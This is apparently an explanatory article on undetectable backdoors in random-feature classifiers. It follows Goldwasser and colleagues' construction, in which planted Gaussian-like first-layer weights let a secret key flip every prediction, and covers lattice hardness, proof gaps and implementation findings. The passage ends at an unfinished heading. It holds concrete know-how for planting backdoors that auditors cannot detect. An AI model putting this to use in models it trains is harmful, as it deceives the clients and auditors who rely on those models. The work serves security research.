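# White-box undetectable backdoors in random-feature networks

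## Random-feature networks and the meaning of an undetectable backdoor

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever planted it change the model's output on inputs of their choosing, while the model behaves normally for everyone else. In much of the earlier work, attackers plant backdoors by altering training examples, and other researchers look for the traces this leaves. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied an attacker who leaves the training data and training program unchanged and tampers only with the random numbers the program uses. They proved, for two simple kinds of neural network, that no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even when the tester has every weight, provided that certain problems about lattices and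 graphs are as hard as specialists believe.

The problem arises whenever one party trains a model and another has to rely on it. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a bank hires a company named Snoogle to train a classifier that decides whether to approve a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy by testing it on labelled applications it has kept back. But Snoogle may have trained the classifier so that a small alteration, such as changing the last digits of the requested amount, turns any refusal into an approval. It could then sell applicants instructions for making the alteration as a "profile-cleaning" service. Applications altered in this way almost never turn up by chance, so the bank's sample will contain none. The bank also has the network itself, and can study the weights for as long as its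 time and computing power allow.

### Learning with random features

Both results concern random-feature networks, which have one hidden layer. The training program draws that layer's weights at random, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output layer.

Take the cosine version, known as random Fourier features (RFF). An input x is a list of D numbers. For each of the m hidden units the program draws a vector g of D independent standard Gaussian numbers and a phase b, uniform between 0 and 1. The unit then computes

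φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products. With D = 2, g = (0.5, −1.2), b = 0.25 and x = (0.3, 0.1), the inner product is 0.03 and the unit's value is cos(2π · 0.28), about −0.19. The m units together turn every training input into a list of m such values. On those lists the program fits a linear separator, a vector w of m output weights, by whatever method the client likes. The finished classifier is

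h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Applying a linear separator to the cosine values instead of the raw inputs gives a curved boundary in the input space rather than a flat one.

Random, untrained features are useful because they can stand in for a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. A kernel method classifies a new input by its similarity to the training examples. In its usual form, it needs the similarity of every pair of training examples, which for 100,000 examples means ten billion numbers. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) showed that the inner product of two inputs' feature lists, suitably scaled, approximates the kernel's score for that pair. A fast linear method on the features therefore gives nearly the same results as the slow kernel method on the inputs.

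For the features above, the kernel takes a few lines to derive. By the product rule for cosines, 2φ(x)φ(x') is the sum of two terms,

cos(2π⟨g, x − x'⟩) + cos(2π(⟨g, x + x'⟩ + 2b)).

Average over the random phase first. As b runs from 0 to 1, the angle in the second term makes exactly two full turns, so that term averages to zero. In the first term, ⟨g, x − x'⟩ is a Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation ‖x − x'‖, the distance between the inputs. The average of cos(tZ) over a standard Gaussian Z is exp(−t²/2), and here t = 2π‖x − x'‖. What remains is

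K(x, x') = exp(−2π²‖x − x'‖²).

This is a Gaussian kernel. People usually write it as exp(−‖x − x'‖²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ is the distance over which similarity fades, and matching the two expressions gives ℓ = 1/(2π), about 0.16. Two inputs have similarity 0.82 at a distance of 0.1, 0.007 at a distance of 0.5, and about three in a billion at a distance of 1. So the client has to scale the data until inputs that should count as similar are within a few tenths of each other. Otherwise, every input will have almost no similarity to any other.

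A network of finite width only estimates this average, with an error of about 1/√m for a given pair, or roughly 0.01 with 10,000 units. To make the estimate accurate for all pairs at once, Goldwasser and colleagues set the width at around D log D divided by the square of the tolerated error. The honest algorithm therefore draws many Gaussian numbers, D for each hidden unit, and nobody expects to see a pattern in them.

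### What counts as a backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor is a training algorithm that uses the same data as the honest one and returns a classifier h̃ and a secret backdoor key. Activate takes an input x and the key and returns a new input x'. The distance between x and x', in a norm fixed beforehand, must stay below a stated bound, and for every x in a specified set of inputs, h̃(x') must be the opposite of h̃(x).

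The definition uses a specified set of inputs because a construction may fail on a few, such as those almost exactly on the boundary between the classes. The requirement is still strong, since one key has to work across the whole set. This distinguishes a backdoor from an ordinary adversarial example, which is a slightly altered input that a model happens to misclassify. Anyone with the model can look for adversarial examples but usually has to search again for each input, while the holder of a backdoor key doesn't need to search.

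To require that the backdoor be hidden, the definition adds a third algorithm, Train, which is the honest procedure the client asked for. A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, the classifiers that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train returns.

The reference to a named algorithm matters because a first layer of pure Gaussian noise is what the bank should expect if it ordered random Fourier features, but would be obviously odd if it ordered a network with every layer trained. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), a later attempt to extend the idea to pre-trained image classifiers, makes the point in statistical terms: a known random distribution of weights provides a natural null hypothesis, whereas the weights of a pre-trained model follow no distribution that anyone can write down.

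Undetectability implies that a planted network must be about as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise the bank could tell them apart by testing them on held-out applications. It also makes robustness hard to verify. If Train produced only networks with no adversarial examples, an undetectable backdoor for Train would produce networks in which every input covered by the backdoor has an adversarial example, and no efficient procedure could reliably distinguish the two kinds. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to certifying that a classifier is robust.

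### Computational indistinguishability

The definition uses three terms from cryptography. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size n. At n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a billion steps, which a laptop can run in seconds, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹, more than any computer could ever run.

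The advantage of a test is the difference between how often it flags planted networks and how often it flags honest ones. If an auditor's program flags 5.1 per cent of planted networks and 5.0 per cent of honest ones, its advantage is 0.001. That is almost useless for judging a single network, but with a few hundred thousand independently trained networks from the same provider, the auditor could work out which kind the provider sells. Cryptographers therefore require the advantage to be negligible, which means that as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse power of n. Repeating a test polynomially many times cannot turn a negligible advantage into a useful one.

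Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time algorithm, including randomised ones, has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. The distributions may still be very different. For example, suppose one source emits rows of 100 fair coin tosses. Another has a secret set of about fifty columns and picks its bits at random, except that every row must contain an even number of ones within the secret set. Counting the ones in any column or comparing any two columns doesn't distinguish the sources. Someone with unlimited time could still find the secret set from 200 rows by trying all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) sets of columns, because almost certainly no other set would fit the rule in every row.

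These two sources are nevertheless easy to distinguish. The even-number rule is a linear equation, so Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the secret set in roughly a million steps. Passing the obvious statistical tests is therefore weak evidence that two sources are indistinguishable. If the second source breaks its rule in one row out of ten, elimination fails, because it adds rows together and the errors accumulate. Running more tests can't settle whether a better method would succeed, so a claim that the sources are indistinguishable has to rely on a hardness assumption. The planted weights in a cosine network follow a similar noisy hidden rule, with real numbers instead of bits.

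All of this describes what happens as n grows without limit, so it yields no guarantee for a network of one particular size.

### What the auditor may see

The strength of an undetectability claim depends on what the auditor can see. In the weakest version that Goldwasser and colleagues define, the auditor sees only summary statistics of the classifier's performance, which is all the bank gets from its held-out applications. A black-box auditor can submit any input and read the output, as often as polynomial time allows. A white-box auditor receives a complete description of the network, including all its weights and connections. Since a white-box auditor can run the network and so do everything a black-box auditor can, any backdoor that is undetectable with white-box access is also undetectable with black-box access.

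Here, "white-box" and "black-box" describe the detector's access to the network. This often causes confusion, because much of the literature on attacks uses "white-box" to describe the attacker's access. The attacker here has full access in both cases, having trained the network.

A backdoor can be undetectable with black-box access but easy to find with white-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to backdoor any classifier by adding a check for a valid digital signature hidden in the input. A black-box auditor would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as the minimal assumption in this setting. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the signature check as easy to discover by looking at the weights, so a bank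 that bought such a network from Snoogle could detect the backdoor that way.

Inspecting the weights of a random-feature network does not help an auditor detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues' result holds even when the auditor also has the training data. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and Dunn (2026) built the cosine version and compared honest and backdoored models separately on their weights and on their behaviour alone.

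### The two results

In both constructions, Backdoor differs from the honest algorithm, Train, only in how it draws the first-layer weights. Train draws them from the standard Gaussian distribution, while Backdoor uses a distribution with a secret direction built into it. The rest of the training follows the client's specification.

It remains to prove that adding the key to an input changes the network's answer, and that the planted weights are computationally indistinguishable from Gaussian ones. The second claim implies that the finished networks are also computationally indistinguishable, because every later step is an efficient computation that anyone could carry out. If an auditor had a fast test that separated planted networks from honest ones, they could use a batch of vectors of unknown origin as a first layer, complete the training, and apply the test to the result to learn whether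 the vectors were planted or Gaussian.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for any data distribution, cosine networks can be given a backdoor that is white-box undetectable with respect to the random Fourier features algorithm. The backdoor's key can be very sparse. For any fixed ε > 0, the number of coordinates it changes and its length can both be kept below about D^ε. To activate an input, the holder adds the key s to it, and every hidden unit's value becomes very nearly its negative. This reverses the prediction for every input whose margin, the distance of the network's score from zero, is not vanishingly small.

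The theorem rests on an assumption about lattices. A lattice is the set of points reached from the origin by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors, like the crossings on a sheet of graph paper, but skewed and in many dimensions. Finding short lattice vectors is hard when the given vectors are long and nearly parallel. The theorem assumes that at least one of two lattice problems has no polynomial-time quantum algorithm. One is to decide whether the shortest nonzero lattice vector is below a given length or exceeds it by some polynomial factor (GapSVP). The other is to find a full set of independent lattice vectors whose lengths are within a polynomial factor of the best possible (SIVP). An intermediate problem, continuous learning with errors (CLWE), links these two problems to the planted weights. The task in CLWE is to distinguish Gaussian vectors paired with random numbers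 from Gaussian vectors paired with numbers that depend, with some noise, on a secret direction.

This is a worst-case assumption, and that makes it comparatively safe: to refute it, someone would need fast quantum algorithms that solve both tasks on every lattice, including the most awkward. Recent news has not done so. In November 2026 Anthropic circulated a quantum algorithm that attacks certain problems on module lattices, a family with extra algebraic structure, in only slightly more than polynomial time. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. The cosine theorem needs hardness only for lattices in general, so it stands. (The weaknesses in other internet cryptography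 that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December are unrelated to the lattice results.)

The "slight perturbation" that activates the backdoor is small by some measures but large by others. In the formal version of the theorem, a key with k nonzero coordinates has length γ = 2√k. For D = 10,000 and k = 100, this length is 20, well below √D = 100, the order of distance at which Goldwasser and colleagues expect adversarial examples to occur naturally. But it is about 125 times the network's own length scale of 0.16, and rescaling the data does not change that ratio because the key scales with it. The perturbation changes only one coordinate in a hundred, but it moves those coordinates by about 2 on average, in units where a shift of 0.5 already makes two inputs look unrelated to an honest network. The example of a loan applicant who adjusts the last digits of a single number therefore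 understates the change.

The second result concerns ReLU networks, whose hidden units output ⟨g, x⟩ when it is positive and zero otherwise. The honest algorithm draws Gaussian weights, averages the hidden units' outputs and compares the average with a threshold, which is the only parameter it fits to the data. The planted weights have slightly higher variance along a secret direction v, a unit vector with fewer than about √D nonzero coordinates. Adding a multiple λv to an input raises the hidden units' average output above the threshold. The backdoor can only turn refusals into approvals, which is all that Snoogle's customers want.

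Finding the raised variance means solving the sparse PCA problem, which is hard if the planted clique problem is hard. The planted clique problem starts with a random graph on n vertices, in which each pair is joined with probability one half. Someone may then have picked a group of vertices and joined all of them to one another, and the task is to decide whether this was done. No polynomial-time algorithm is assumed to be able to do this when the group is much smaller than √n. Later papers sometimes confuse the hardness assumptions behind the two constructions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes both as relying on sparse PCA, but the cosine proof does not use it.

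The ReLU result is also less finished than the cosine one. Goldwasser and colleagues present it as a claim with a sketched proof, for inputs of length 1, and say they did not try to optimise it. They included it to show that the same method works with a different activation function and a different hard problem.

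## The proof for cosine networks: how planted weights reverse every prediction

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem for cosine networks uses a key with k = D^(1/c) nonzero coordinates, where c can be any whole number, and length γ = 2√k. With D = 10,000 and c = 4, the key changes ten coordinates and has length 6.3. Ten coordinates would be far too few to keep the key secret, but the small number makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The key's secrecy depends on the hardness of CLWE, but proving that it reverses the network's predictions requires only some trigonometry and an assumption about the margin.

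### Drawing the key and the weights

Snoogle, the dishonest provider in the loan example, first draws the key s. It picks a uniformly random direction in k dimensions, scales it to length 2√k, and assigns the k numbers to k randomly chosen coordinates of the D in s. The other coordinates are zero. The nonzero ones have a typical size of 2 for any k.

The first-layer weights come next, with one row g of D numbers for each hidden unit. In an honest row, ⟨g, s⟩ is a Gaussian number with standard deviation γ, so at k = 10 it might be −4.13, 0.88 or 7.31. In a planted row, it is always close to a half-integer, such as −4.5, 0.5 or 7.5. Snoogle can produce a planted row by trial and error. It draws k Gaussian numbers for the coordinates where the key is nonzero, computes their inner product with the key, and adds a little Gaussian noise with standard deviation β. If the result is very close to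 a half-integer, it keeps the k numbers. Otherwise, it draws again. The other D − k coordinates get ordinary Gaussian numbers, which don't affect ⟨g, s⟩ because the key is zero there.

Snoogle then draws the phases and trains the output layer honestly. To activate an input x, the key holder submits x + s. (In the printed pseudocode for the planted units, the phase stands outside the factor 2π. This must be a slip, since the proof uses the correct formula. Phases confined to the first radian would give the network away at once.)

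*Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLWE and obtained the pancake distribution from it by keeping only the samples whose noisy product with the secret direction is close to a whole number. Whole numbers would be useless for a backdoor, because a cosine does not change when its angle moves by complete turns. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore adapt the method by keeping the samples close to a half-integer. This doesn't make the distribution any easier to recognise. The task in CLWE is to tell noisy products from uniform random numbers, both modulo 1, and adding ½ to all of them moves the products near 0 to near ½ and leaves the uniform numbers uniform.

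Exact half-integers would make the key more reliable, but Snoogle cannot safely use them because Bruna and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that solves CLWE when there is no noise.

The last step is to justify padding the vectors with ordinary Gaussian coordinates. Suppose an auditor had a fast test for planted rows with D coordinates. Given k-dimensional vectors that are either Gaussian or pancake, the auditor could place them on k random positions, fill the remaining positions with Gaussian numbers, and run the test. Gaussian vectors would become honest rows and pancake vectors would become planted ones, so the test would also distinguish the two in k dimensions. Since D = k^c, a running time polynomial in D is also polynomial in k, and the hardness of the k-dimensional problem therefore carries over. That hardness is the only source of secrecy in the argument, so a key with ten nonzero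 coordinates is no better protected in a network with a million inputs than in one with a hundred.

### The pancakes at k = 10

Let u be the direction of the key, so that s = γu, and let t = ⟨g, u⟩ be the component of a weight row along that direction. For an honest row, t is a standard Gaussian. For a planted row, γt is near a half-integer, so t is near ±0.5/γ, ±1.5/γ, ±2.5/γ and so on. At k = 10, these values are ±0.08, ±0.24, ±0.40 and so on, spaced 1/γ ≈ 0.16 apart. Planted rows therefore lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to the key. They are exactly Gaussian in the other nine directions of the active coordinates and in all 9,990 inactive coordinates.

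The density of t in the half-integer version is proportional to

exp(−t²/2) · Σⱼ exp(−(j + ½ − γt)²/(2β²)),

where j runs over all whole numbers. The first factor is the ordinary bell curve, and the sum keeps only what lies close to a layer. Completing the square turns the product into a mixture of narrow Gaussians. The layer numbered j has its centre at γ(j + ½)/(γ² + β²) and standard deviation β/√(γ² + β²), and a row falls into it with probability proportional to exp(−(j + ½)²/(2(γ² + β²))). When β is small, the centre is almost exactly (j + ½)/γ and the thickness is about β/γ. The thickness is thus a fraction β of the gap between layers.

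Collins and colleagues used this form to draw planted rows without discarding any. Their sampler picks a layer at random with the stated probabilities, picks a position within it, and then draws ordinary Gaussian values for every direction perpendicular to the key.

For k = 10, there are 26 layers within two standard deviations of the centre. Each of the two innermost layers holds about 6.3 per cent of the rows, and the layer where ⟨g, s⟩ is near 3.5 holds about 5.4 per cent. These shares follow the bell curve closely. Even someone who knew the secret direction and drew a histogram of t would see nothing unusual with bars 0.16 wide. With β = 0.001 and much finer bars, the histogram would be almost entirely empty except for spikes 0.16 apart.

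Anyone who has the key can therefore confirm the backdoor immediately. An honest row has about a 1 in 500 chance of falling within 0.001 of a half-integer, so an honest network would almost never have such rows in both of its first two units, let alone in thousands.

### Why every hidden unit changes sign

Consider a single hidden unit and write p = ⟨g, x⟩ + b for its angle at the input x, measured in turns. The unit outputs cos(2πp). Write the row's product with the key as ⟨g, s⟩ = j + ½ + δ, where j is a whole number and δ is the small deviation from the half-integer. At the activated input the angle is p + j + ½ + δ turns, and so the unit outputs

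cos(2π(p + δ) + 2πj + π) = −cos(2π(p + δ)).

The term 2πj is a whole number of turns, so it doesn't change the cosine. The term π is half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. The unit's new value is therefore the negative of its old one, apart from the effect of the small deviation δ.

If p = 0.10 and ⟨g, s⟩ = 3.502, the unit outputs cos(2π · 0.10) = 0.809 at x. At x + s the angle is 3.602 turns, so the output is cos(2π · 3.602) = −0.802. If ⟨g, s⟩ were exactly 3.5, the output would be −0.809.

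The value of j differs from one unit to the next, and so does p, but neither matters. Here is a network with three hidden units, of which the first is the one just described:

| Hidden unit | Angle p at x, in turns | ⟨g, s⟩ | Output at x | Output at x + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 3.502 | 0.809 | −0.802 |
| 2 | 0.37 | −8.499 | −0.685 | 0.689 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.499 | 0.426 | −0.420 |

Suppose training produces the output weights 0.6, −0.64 and 0.48. The network's score is then 1.128 at x and −1.124 at x + s, so the predicted class changes. If training instead produces 0.6, 0.64 and −0.48, the score is −0.157 at x and 0.162 at x + s, so the predicted class also changes.

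The same happens for any output weights, because multiplying every feature by −1 multiplies their weighted sum by −1. Snoogle therefore doesn't need to know how the client wants the output layer trained, or on what data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the backdoor works even if the client insists on a method that produces certifiably robust linear classifiers. Such a method protects against small changes in the list of features, but the key flips the sign of every feature.

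The argument requires a linear separator without a constant term, which is how the random-features algorithm defines it. Many software libraries add a constant by default. With a constant, the key reverses the prediction only on inputs whose weighted sum is larger in absolute value than the constant. For example, if the weighted sum is 0.3 and the constant is 0.5, the score is 0.8 before the backdoor is activated and 0.2 after, so the class stays the same.

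The derivation holds for every x, so shifting any input by s very nearly negates the planted network's score. Subtracting the key s has the same effect as adding it. Adding it twice restores the original prediction, because twice a half-integer is a whole number.

### How accurate the half-integers must be

The deviations δ change each feature slightly, and with a million hidden units those changes might add up. To bound the total, note that cos(2πp) changes at most 2π times as fast as p, so a unit's output at x + s differs from its exact negative by at most 2π|δ|. Suppose every deviation is at most k^(−b). (This exponent b has nothing to do with the phase, for which Goldwasser and colleagues use the same letter.) If the output weights form a vector of length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the combined error in the score to

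2π · √m · k^(−b).

The prediction always changes when the margin at x is larger than this bound. Goldwasser and colleagues omit the factor 2π, which doesn't affect the theorem but changes the numbers. With the factor included, for k = 10 and a million hidden units, the bound is 6.3 when b = 3 and 0.063 when b = 5.

Snoogle controls b through the noise. If β = k^(−i) with i larger than b, a deviation of k^(−b) from the half-integer is k^(i−b) standard deviations. At k = 10, with b = 5 and i = 6, that is ten standard deviations, and the chance that a given row deviates that far is below 10⁻²¹. As k grows, the chance becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense.

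The theorem also requires a lower limit on the margin. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the client's training method returns output weights of length 1 that give every input a margin of more than 1/m^a, for some constant a. With a million hidden units and a = 1, the margin only has to exceed one millionth. Taken literally, though, the assumption fails for any useful classifier on a connected region of inputs, because the score varies continuously and must be zero somewhere between an input in one class and an input in the other.

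This does little harm, because the key still works on every input that meets the assumption, which is all the definition of a backdoor requires. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that the key holder could handle the exceptions with standard methods for finding adversarial examples, since a small change is enough to move an input so close to the boundary across it.

It remains to choose b, and at this point the published proof has a gap. Goldwasser and colleagues take b greater than a + 10 and say that the conclusion follows because m is at least as large as the input dimension. But a wider network makes the combined error larger and the guaranteed margin smaller, so the proof needs an upper limit on m instead. Collins and colleagues noticed that nothing in the paper justifies the choice. What the final step requires, they point out, is

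√m · k^(−b) < m^(−a), or equivalently m^(a+½) < k^b.

(The paper's rearranged version has the exponent ½ − a, evidently a misprint.) If the width is m = k^r, the condition becomes b > r(a + ½). With k = 10 and a million hidden units, r is 6, so for a = 2, b must exceed 15. The published rule would allow b = 13, but the bound on the error is then about 10⁻¹⁰ even without the factor 2π, which is a hundred times the guaranteed margin of 10⁻¹².

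This is easy to fix because the theorem already assumes that the input dimension and the accuracy parameters are polynomially related. That assumption keeps the width below some fixed power of k, so r is a constant, and Snoogle can choose a large enough constant b.

A larger b, however, requires a smaller β, and therefore a stronger hardness assumption. With Bruna and colleagues' reduction, the theorem relies on lattice problems being hard to solve even to within a factor of roughly k/β. This factor grows as β shrinks, so cruder approximations must also be hard to find. Storing the weights as 32-bit numbers sets a further limit, because rounding shifts ⟨g, s⟩ by about 10⁻⁷ at k = 10, whatever value Snoogle intended.

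### What a given error does to a feature

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound allows for output weights that line up perfectly with the deviations, and honest training has no reason to produce such weights. A more realistic estimate comes from expanding the activated feature:

−cos(2π(p + δ)) = −cos(2πδ) · cos(2πp) + sin(2πδ) · sin(2πp).

The first term is the original feature with its sign reversed, shrunk by the factor cos(2πδ). The second is uncorrelated with the original, because cos(2πp) · sin(2πp) averages to zero over a uniform random phase. The correlation between the feature's values at x and at x + s is therefore −cos(2πδ). An exact half-integer (δ = 0) gives a correlation of −1.

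Small errors weaken the reversal only slightly. The correlation is −0.998 with an error of 0.01, −0.95 with an error of 0.05, and −0.81 with an error of 0.1. At 0.25 the correlation is zero, because the activated feature is sin(2πp), which over a random phase has the same sign as the original only half the time. An error of 0.5 turns the half-integer into a whole number and leaves the feature unchanged.

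In a planted network the deviations are approximately Gaussian with standard deviation β, and the average of cos(2πδ) over them is ρ = exp(−2π²β²). If the output weights have length 1 and do not depend on the deviations, the score at x + s is −ρ times the score at x, plus a random error with standard deviation √((1 − ρ²)/2). For β = 0.05, the factor ρ is 0.95 and the standard deviation of the error is about 0.22, so an input with a score of 0.7 changes class about 999 times in 1,000. This estimate does not depend on the number of hidden units, so the key can work well on most inputs even where the worst-case bound gives no guarantee. Consistent with this estimate, the key reversed more predictions when Collins and colleagues tightened the tolerance in their implementation.

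### How small is the perturbation?

The calculation so far would work for a key of any length, but the length matters because a backdoor is supposed to need only a slight change to the input. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the key's length with √D, a distance that comes from results in high-dimensional geometry. These results show that a random point in D dimensions is very likely to lie within about √D of the boundary of any non-trivial classifier. The key's advantage over natural adversarial examples grows with D, because k can be any small power of D. Goldwasser and colleagues also stress that the key changes few coordinates and none of them enormously, whereas some other attacks change a single coordinate by a huge amount.

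A different picture emerges from the kernel's length scale of 1/(2π), which Goldwasser and colleagues do not consider. Dividing the length of the key by it gives

2√k · 2π = 4π√k,

or about 40 length scales at k = 10, however the client scales the inputs. The kernel's similarity score for two inputs that far apart is exp(−2π² · 40), about 10⁻³⁴³. The same number comes out of the rule for errors: if ⟨g, s⟩ is an honest Gaussian number with standard deviation γ, the average of cos(2π⟨g, s⟩) is exactly exp(−2π²γ²). So for an honest network, the features at x + s are unrelated to those at x. Its prediction there is close to arbitrary, unless x + s happens to fall near other training data.

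Each comparison suits a different kind of data. The figure of √D is natural when every coordinate varies by about 1 between inputs. For such data, a change of 2 in ten coordinates is unremarkable. But two typical inputs are about 140 apart, or almost 900 length scales, so an honest network can't learn anything about one from the other.

Suppose instead that the client scales the data so that typical inputs are one length scale apart. If all 10,000 coordinates contribute equally to that distance, two inputs differ by about 0.0016 in each. Activation moves ten coordinates by about 2, more than a thousand times as much, so a simple check on the range of each coordinate would detect it. Both conditions can hold if the data fall into tight clusters, with similar inputs a few tenths apart and the clusters about √D apart. Collins and colleagues note a related requirement that inputs be continuous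 vectors and remain meaningful to the model after the key changes them.

Snoogle could make the key somewhat shorter. The requirement γ ≥ 2√k comes from Bruna and colleagues' proof, in which a "standard" Gaussian has variance 1/(2π) in each coordinate rather than 1. Goldwasser and colleagues keep 2√k but use weights with variance 1. Converting the units gives a minimum of about 0.8√k, which at k = 10 is a length of 2.5, or 16 length scales. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures*, allow an even smaller γ. They show that CLWE remains hard when γ grows only slightly faster than √(log D), if solving the standard problem of noisy linear equations takes nearly exponential time, as many cryptographers believe.

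γ cannot be much smaller than that. Bruna and colleagues describe a test that computes the covariance of the samples and solves CLWE in time of about exp(γ²), which is polynomial if γ² is only a fixed multiple of log D. For the key to be safe from this test at every polynomial width, γ² must grow faster than log D, and then the kernel similarity exp(−2π²γ²) between x and x + s is negligible. The key therefore has to be long on the kernel's scale. If it were short enough for x and x + s to be similar under an honest network's kernel, the test could detect it from the weights.

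People without the key can change predictions with much smaller perturbations than the backdoor uses. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* defines a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key achieves with the best an efficient attacker can do without it. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its holder an advantage over every such attacker. The paper puts the strength of the cosine construction below 1 and credits this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

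Based on the kernel, an attacker may be able to flip a prediction with a much smaller change than the key. Shifting any ten coordinates by 0.16 each moves the input a distance of 0.5, less than a twelfth of the key's length, and reduces the kernel similarity between the old and new inputs to 0.007. If the new input isn't close to other training data, it is roughly equally likely to fall in either class, so an attacker who can query the network needs about two attempts.

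Someone with the key knows in advance that the prediction will change, and can use the same vector for every applicant whose margin is large enough, without any queries. A random vector of the same kind doesn't give this certainty. When Collins and colleagues added one to the inputs of a backdoored network, about 49 per cent of the predictions changed.

The key also preserves the strength of the prediction. If x has a score of 9, then x + s has a score of about −9. At an arbitrary distant point, the score of a network whose output weights have length 1 is typically within about 0.7 of zero. A bank that sent every decision with a score near zero to a human reviewer would therefore catch most random changes that happen to reverse a decision, but it would miss applications changed with the key.

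However, this control is easy to lose. Activation always adds the same vector, so anyone who obtains copies of one application from before and after Snoogle's "profile cleaning" can recover the key by subtracting the original from the cleaned version.

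## Evidence that planted cosine weights pass as Gaussian

Nobody can currently prove unconditionally that planted cosine weights are undetectable, because such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. Anyone who has the key can check it in seconds, so if P equalled NP, an auditor could find the key quickly too. Goldwasser and colleagues give a conditional proof by showing that a fast test for planted weights would lead to a fast quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Other results show, without any assumption, that some broad families of tests fail. A few attacks succeed against badly chosen keys, which limits how short, sparse and exact a key can be.

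### From lattice problems to a trained network

Take a lattice in k dimensions. Let λ₁ be the length of its shortest nonzero vector, and let λₖ be the smallest length for which the lattice contains k independent vectors no longer than that. The two lattice problems behind the theorem both have an approximation factor α:

- In GapSVP, the input is a lattice and a length d. Either λ₁ is at most d or it is more than αd, and the task is to decide which.
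- In SIVP, the task is to find k independent lattice vectors, none longer than αλₖ.

A larger α makes both problems easier. The Lenstra-Lenstra-Lovász (LLL) algorithm runs in polynomial time but only guarantees a factor of about 2^(k/2). The cosine theorem assumes that, for at least one of the problems, no polynomial-time quantum algorithm achieves a factor that is a fixed power of k.

Four reductions connect this assumption to the finished network. Each shows that a solver for the problem on the right would also solve the problem on the left.

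| Reduction | Source | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice problems to CLWE | Bruna and colleagues | Needs a quantum computer; α is about k/β |
| CLWE to pancakes | Bruna and colleagues, adapted by Goldwasser and colleagues | Many CLWE samples per row; slightly thicker layers |
| Pancakes to sparse pancakes | Goldwasser and colleagues | Hardness depends on k, not on D |
| Sparse pancakes to trained network | Goldwasser and colleagues | One run of the training program |

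In the first and most important reduction, Bruna and colleagues suppose that a program can recognise CLWE samples, and use it to find short lattice vectors. They start with random lattice points spread over a very wide region, which are easy to generate, and then produce points with a narrower and narrower spread.

Each round uses the dual lattice, which consists of all vectors whose inner product with every lattice point is a whole number. Take a target point z + w, where z is a dual vector and w is an unknown offset. For any lattice point y,

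⟨y, z + w⟩ = ⟨y, z⟩ + ⟨y, w⟩.

Since ⟨y, z⟩ is a whole number, only ⟨y, w⟩ remains modulo 1. Adding Gaussian noise hides that y came from a lattice and produces a CLWE sample whose secret direction is that of w. The program outputs only yes or no, but the reduction can work out w by moving the target slightly and measuring how often the output changes. Subtracting w from the target gives the nearest dual vector.

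A quantum procedure from Oded Regev's 2005 work on learning with errors then turns this ability to find nearby dual vectors into a supply of lattice points whose spread is smaller by a factor of γ/√k. Because the theorem requires γ ≥ 2√k, each round at least halves the spread. (For weights of variance 1, as the previous section explained, this minimum is only about 0.8√k. The longer published key is just as well hidden, since the theorem allows any larger γ up to a polynomial limit.)

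Each round may add noise proportional to β and to the current spread. Eventually this noise is too weak to blur the lattice, and the process has to stop. A smaller β makes the process stop earlier, with longer vectors, so the final approximation factor is about k/β, ignoring logarithms. With k = 100 and β = 10⁻⁶, the factor is about 10⁸.

Getting pancakes from CLWE is simpler but uses many samples. The reduction keeps a CLWE sample only if its second entry falls in a window of width about δ, which thickens the layers from β to √(β² + δ²). Bruna and colleagues show that it keeps at least a fraction δ/4 of the samples. Setting both β and δ to about 7 × 10⁻⁷ gives layers with noise 10⁻⁶, but each row may then use as many as 5.7 million samples, and a network with a million hidden units would need about 6 × 10¹². The number of samples is still polynomial, so the theorem holds, but with so many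 needed, the proof only loosely ties the difficulty of auditing one particular network to the difficulty of a lattice problem.

The remaining reductions pad with ordinary Gaussian coordinates and train the output layer honestly, as the earlier sections described. Neither lowers the auditor's advantage.

Bruna and colleagues also extend their result to several perpendicular secret directions, at the cost of dividing the advantage by the number of directions. Their argument adds the directions one at a time and should work equally well for half-integer layers. Snoogle could then plant several keys in the same network, each of which reverses predictions on its own. (Adding two of them at once would cancel the effect.)

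Running the code can't confirm any of this. Collins and colleagues, for example, say they did not try to reproduce some parts of the construction, including the lattice reduction.

### The route through ordinary LWE

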